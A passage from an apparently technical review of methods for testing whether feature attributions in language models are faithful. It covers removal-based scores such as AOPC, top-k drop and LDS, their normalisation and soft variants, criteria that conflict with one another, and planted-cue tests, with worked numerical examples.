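The average drop is 0.36. Removing the words in the opposite order, starting with "a", might give drops of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.45, which average 0.13. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses the average for the attribution's own order as comprehensiveness and the average for the reverse order as sufficiency, so both terms can refer to a single comparison or to a whole curve. The version of AOPC described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) also counts the untouched text as a step with a drop of 0, which would lower the average from 0.36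 to 0.29.

### Removal tests for generated text

A model that writes an answer has no predicted class, so researchers measure the probability of the answer it gave. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use two tests of this kind. Both work with *sources*, which are parts of the input such as words or sentences. The *top-k drop* is

log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the top k sources),

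where X is the input and Y is the text that the model generated from it. If the probability of an answer falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the drop is log 4, or 1.39.

The top-k drop says nothing about the lower-ranked sources. The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, covers all of them in four steps:

1. Remove a random set of sources and record the new probability of the original output.
2. Add up the attribution scores of the sources that remain. This total is the attribution's prediction for that removal.
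3. Repeat this for many random removals.
4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the predictions and the recorded probabilities.

For example, an attribution gives three words the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Four random removals leave the first two words, the first alone, the last two, and the last alone, so the predictions, which are the sums of the remaining words' scores, are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the recorded probabilities are 0.30, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.02, only the middle two are in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

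Cohen-Wang and colleagues used these tests to re-examine attention. Averaging the attention weights of all heads gave poor attributions for one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned a separate coefficient for each head from the effects of random removals, using 2,000 texts with 32 removals each. On new texts, the weighted heads consistently did better than plain averaging or gradients, and about as well as a much slower method that fits a new model for every text, using many removals. By this test, attention contains information about what influences the output, but plain averaging over heads can obscure it.

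### Methods that resemble the test

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used removals both to train their method and to score it. This is consistent with their definition of an influential source as one whose removal changes the output. Scoring by removal puts methods based on a different idea of importance at a disadvantage.

Sometimes the advantage is mathematically guaranteed. Leave-one-out attribution removes each source in turn and scores it by the resulting drop. Its top source always has the largest drop, so no other method can get a higher top-1 drop on any text.

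In practice, the advantage is less reliable because fast methods only approximate the removals. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, with ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals. On one question-answering dataset, AttriBoT had the larger top-1 drop with Qwen3 8B (92, compared with 45 for ContextCite), but ContextCite had the larger drop with Llama 3 8B (42, compared with 23 for AttriBoT). ContextCite had the higher LDS with both models, as expected, because it learns to predict the effects of random removals.

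The paper proposes scoring by correct answers instead of probabilities. It measures the model's accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the top k passages, and without those passages. Two ratios then express the results as shares of the benefit that the full context brings:

utility = (accuracy with top k only − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none),

removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

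Utility and removal impact are similar to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the two scores can differ widely. With Qwen3 32B, the three passages that the TracLLM method ranked highest out of six had a utility of 1.00 but a removal impact of 0.44. Those three passages were enough to recover the whole benefit, but the other three could recover more than half of it without them.

TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine settings, although it rarely led on top-k drop and never on LDS. The accuracy-based scores come from cybersecurity questions and the other scores from different datasets, so some of the change in ranking may come from the texts. The change therefore doesn't prove that the probability-based tests gave TracLLM the wrong rank.

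The paper also notes that removing a passage may not change a model's output if the model learned the same fact in training. After the researchers fine-tuned models on some of the material, scores from the three methods based on output probabilities shifted downwards. A low score in this case correctly indicates that the model didn't need the passage, but it misleads a user who wants to know which passage supports the answer.

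### Unnatural inputs

Removing words can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines this problem. In its simplest example, a developer trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. The mask never appeared with a sentiment label during training, so the output for it depends largely on the model's random starting weights and on settings the developer chose for other reasons.

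Suppose models from two training runs both assign "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first assigns the mask 0.50 and the second assigns it 0.80. The importance of "superb" is then 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 in the first run and 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

To make models handle missing words better, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. But it also gives the researcher a different model to explain, so the method is more suitable for a developer who can still change the training than for an auditor who has to judge a finished product.

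They also compared methods with a random search for high-scoring sets of words, using the same computing budget. Only their own new method, which searches directly for the words that do best on the test, consistently beat the random search. Established methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients did not meet this fairly modest standard.

There is no settled choice of what should replace a removed word. Edin and colleagues used the mask token for BERT and an end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the removed source. Even when the edited text reads naturally, the result can be hard to interpret. Deleting "not" from "The film is not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, so the drop reflects both the loss of the word and the changed meaning of the remaining words.

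### Different limits in different models

A removal score also reflects how a model combines its words. Edin and colleagues show this with four small models, each of which takes four features and outputs 1 when all are present. The first two are weighted sums, one with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the other with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The third outputs 0.7 if either of the first two features is present and adds 0.3 if either of the last two is. The fourth uses the same values but requires both features of a pair.

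For the sum with evenly spread weights, the correct attribution has an AOPC of only 0.75. Removing the inputs in the order it gives lowers the output by 0.4, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the cumulative drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. For the sum dominated by one weight, the correct attribution reaches 0.90. Edin and colleagues searched all orderings for the highest and lowest AOPC of each model. The table also gives the average over all orderings, calculated from the same formulas.

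| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Random order | Random order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, spread weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sum, one dominant weight | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Either feature of a pair | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Both features of a pair | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The best possible ordering for the "either" model scores 0.60, which is lower than the worst possible ordering scores for the "both" model. We therefore can't compare the quality of the two models' attributions by their raw scores.

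Edin and colleagues correct for this with

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Trying every ordering is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, a search can build orderings one word at a time and keep only the most promising. Keeping five was enough for most of the datasets tested, but the news dataset needed 1,000. For BERT, a text with 100 features took about a minute on a fast graphics processor.

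The highest attainable AOPC also differed between real models. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores sometimes changed the ranking of models substantially. On news texts, the Kendall correlation between the comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalising was only 0.25. Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies in leading venues that had compared models by their raw scores.

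Rankings of attribution methods within one model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Normalising applies the same limits to all methods on a single text, so it can't reorder them there, but it can change their order in an average over many texts by giving more weight to texts with a narrow range.

Even after normalisation, random order scores differently on different models. As the last column of the table shows, a normalised score of 0.5 is better than random order for the "either" model and worse than random order for the "both" model. Edin and colleagues tested eight methods but did not include a random ordering, so it is hard to tell how much of a remaining difference between models comes from the attributions. For example, the same method scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another for long Yelp reviews.

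### Soft removal

Deleting words outright also discards the sizes of the scores. *Soft* tests use them by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score, which has to lie between 0 and 1. If the random draw goes against a word, the researcher sets its internal representation to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes two such measures. They are based on the Hellinger distance between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after a change,

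D = √[½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²],

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i before and after. If D₀ is the distance after zeroing every word, then

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀,

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀.

D_keep is the distance when each word is kept with a probability equal to its score, and D_remove is the distance when each word is removed with that probability. Higher is better for both measures.

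Soft sufficiency is flawed because a method can raise it just by giving every word a higher score, which keeps more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Value Zeroing, a method that blanks out each token's representation and measures the effect, kept eight. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, the second highest among eight methods, and Value Zeroing had the lowest, at 0.032.

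To correct this, the researchers raise all of a method's scores to a power α, which they choose so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.4. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.22, so α = 2 for π = 0.22. The words' ranking by score stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

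On the same film reviews, random scores then fell to last place, and Value Zeroing rose into the top two. The attributions were the same, and only the amount of text kept in the test had changed.

The corrected comprehensiveness test is less convincing. On short film reviews, random scores ranked first of nine methods for one of the two main language models and second for the other. If random scores rank this high, the test can't distinguish good attributions from uninformative ones on those texts.

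The same paper introduces Grad-ELLM, which had the highest average corrected comprehensiveness for both models. For one model, it would rank fourth without a single dataset that has unusually large values. Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine for both models on an older test, which adds words back in order of importance and records how soon the original answer returns. The researchers suggest that its scores are spread over many words, so small errors can change their order. The older test covered three of the five datasets, which may explain part of the difference in rank.

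### Criteria that reverse each other

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even with perfect measurements and no noise. They compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with *infidelity*, which tests whether scores predict the size of the model's response:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)².

In their example, the researcher removes one feature at a time, so the predicted change is simply that feature's score. Lower infidelity is better.

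A model scores 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The model scores 1 with just features 1 and 2, 7 with just 2 and 3, 6 with just 3 and 4, and 5 with just 1 and 4. The table compares three attributions, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
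|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one criterion. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves almost none of the output, because feature 1 matters only in combination with others. The example shows that these criteria can conflict, but not how often they do on real texts.

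Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. A highlighted set of words can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the highlighting doesn't show which is meant. They break each of eight criteria into the altered inputs it uses, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. Someone who chooses a criterion then has to justify each part by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it, and its purpose.

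Shanklin and colleagues try this on American credit decisions, where a lender has to notify a rejected applicant of the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed comparing the applicant with an approved profile and using Shapley values to divide the difference among factors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short.

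When factors act together, the setting doesn't determine the choice. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score together but nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

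The approach narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. For text, an auditor who suspects that a verdict depends on a person's name would use comprehensiveness, while a user who wants a short excerpt that supports the verdict would use sufficiency. A developer who wants to predict the effect of edits would use LDS or infidelity.

### Planted cues

Researchers can also avoid a reference distribution by building a case in which they know the decisive word. Bastings and colleagues did this with the meaningless tokens described at the start. Once a model has learned to use such a token, the researcher computes the attribution for each test text and records how often the token ranks first. Before this test, the researcher must check that the model relies on the token, because otherwise a faithful attribution would look wrong. The chance level is easy to calculate; in a text of 50 words with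 one planted token, a random attribution ranks the token first 2% of the time.

A researcher can put a cue in a prompt without training the model, as in the "Say the word green" prompts of Gohari Sadr and colleagues. For a less obvious cue, the researcher could tell the model to answer "B" whenever a passage contains "violet", then check that its answer changes when the word is removed.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* uses known labels for whole passages. Its dataset has 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from material used to fine-tune the model and three from material kept out of fine-tuning. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer without context after fine-tuning but not before. They then used attribution scores to predict which passages the model already knew. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared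 with 50% for random guessing.

This is a weaker form of ground truth than a planted token, because the researchers knew where each passage came from but not whether the model used it for a particular answer. The attribution methods were also not presented as ways to identify where knowledge comes from, so some of the failure may come from the rule that turned scores into guesses.

A planted cue can test whether an attribution method is able to find a strong, isolated cause. It can also test a removal test, which should give a better score to an attribution that ranks the cue first than to one that misses it. This check would be useful for the soft comprehensiveness test, on which random scores did so well.

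A method that finds planted cues may still fail on natural text. If it gives high scores to any rare token, it would find a planted token such as "#0" without reflecting the model's reasoning, so the researcher should also insert rare tokens that have no effect. In ordinary reviews, the model's prediction may depend on many words that each contribute a little, or on phrases such as "not bad", where neither word has its usual effect. Cues made of two tokens that matter only together would be more like natural text, but the researcher still has to decide which natural patterns to imitate.

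### Removal tests alongside a reference

Removal tests can help explain why an attribution and human marks disagree, with random words as a control. Suppose that removing five words from each review lowers the model's score by an average of 0.40 for the attribution's words, 0.15 for people's words and 0.05 for random words. The model then relies more on the attribution's words than on people's. If people's words caused the larger drop instead, the attribution would probably have missed something.

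The equivalent test for Zhou and colleagues' attention heads would remove a head's top ten words from each document and measure how much the original summary's probability falls. The control would remove ten other words from similar positions. This test would partly repeat the comparison with summary persistence. A model is more likely to write a word that it can copy from the document, so removing any word that appears in the summary would tend to lower the summary's probability.

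Even testing every possible removal of words would not yield a standard importance distribution. An eight-word text has 256 possible subsets, and a researcher could record the model's output for each one, but turning those outputs into eight scores still requires a rule. Different rules can give different scores from the same outputs, even when each is calculated correctly. Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" each raise the probability of a positive verdict by 0.7 on their own, and the two together raise it by the same amount. Leave-one-out then gives each word 0, while Shapley values give each 0.35.
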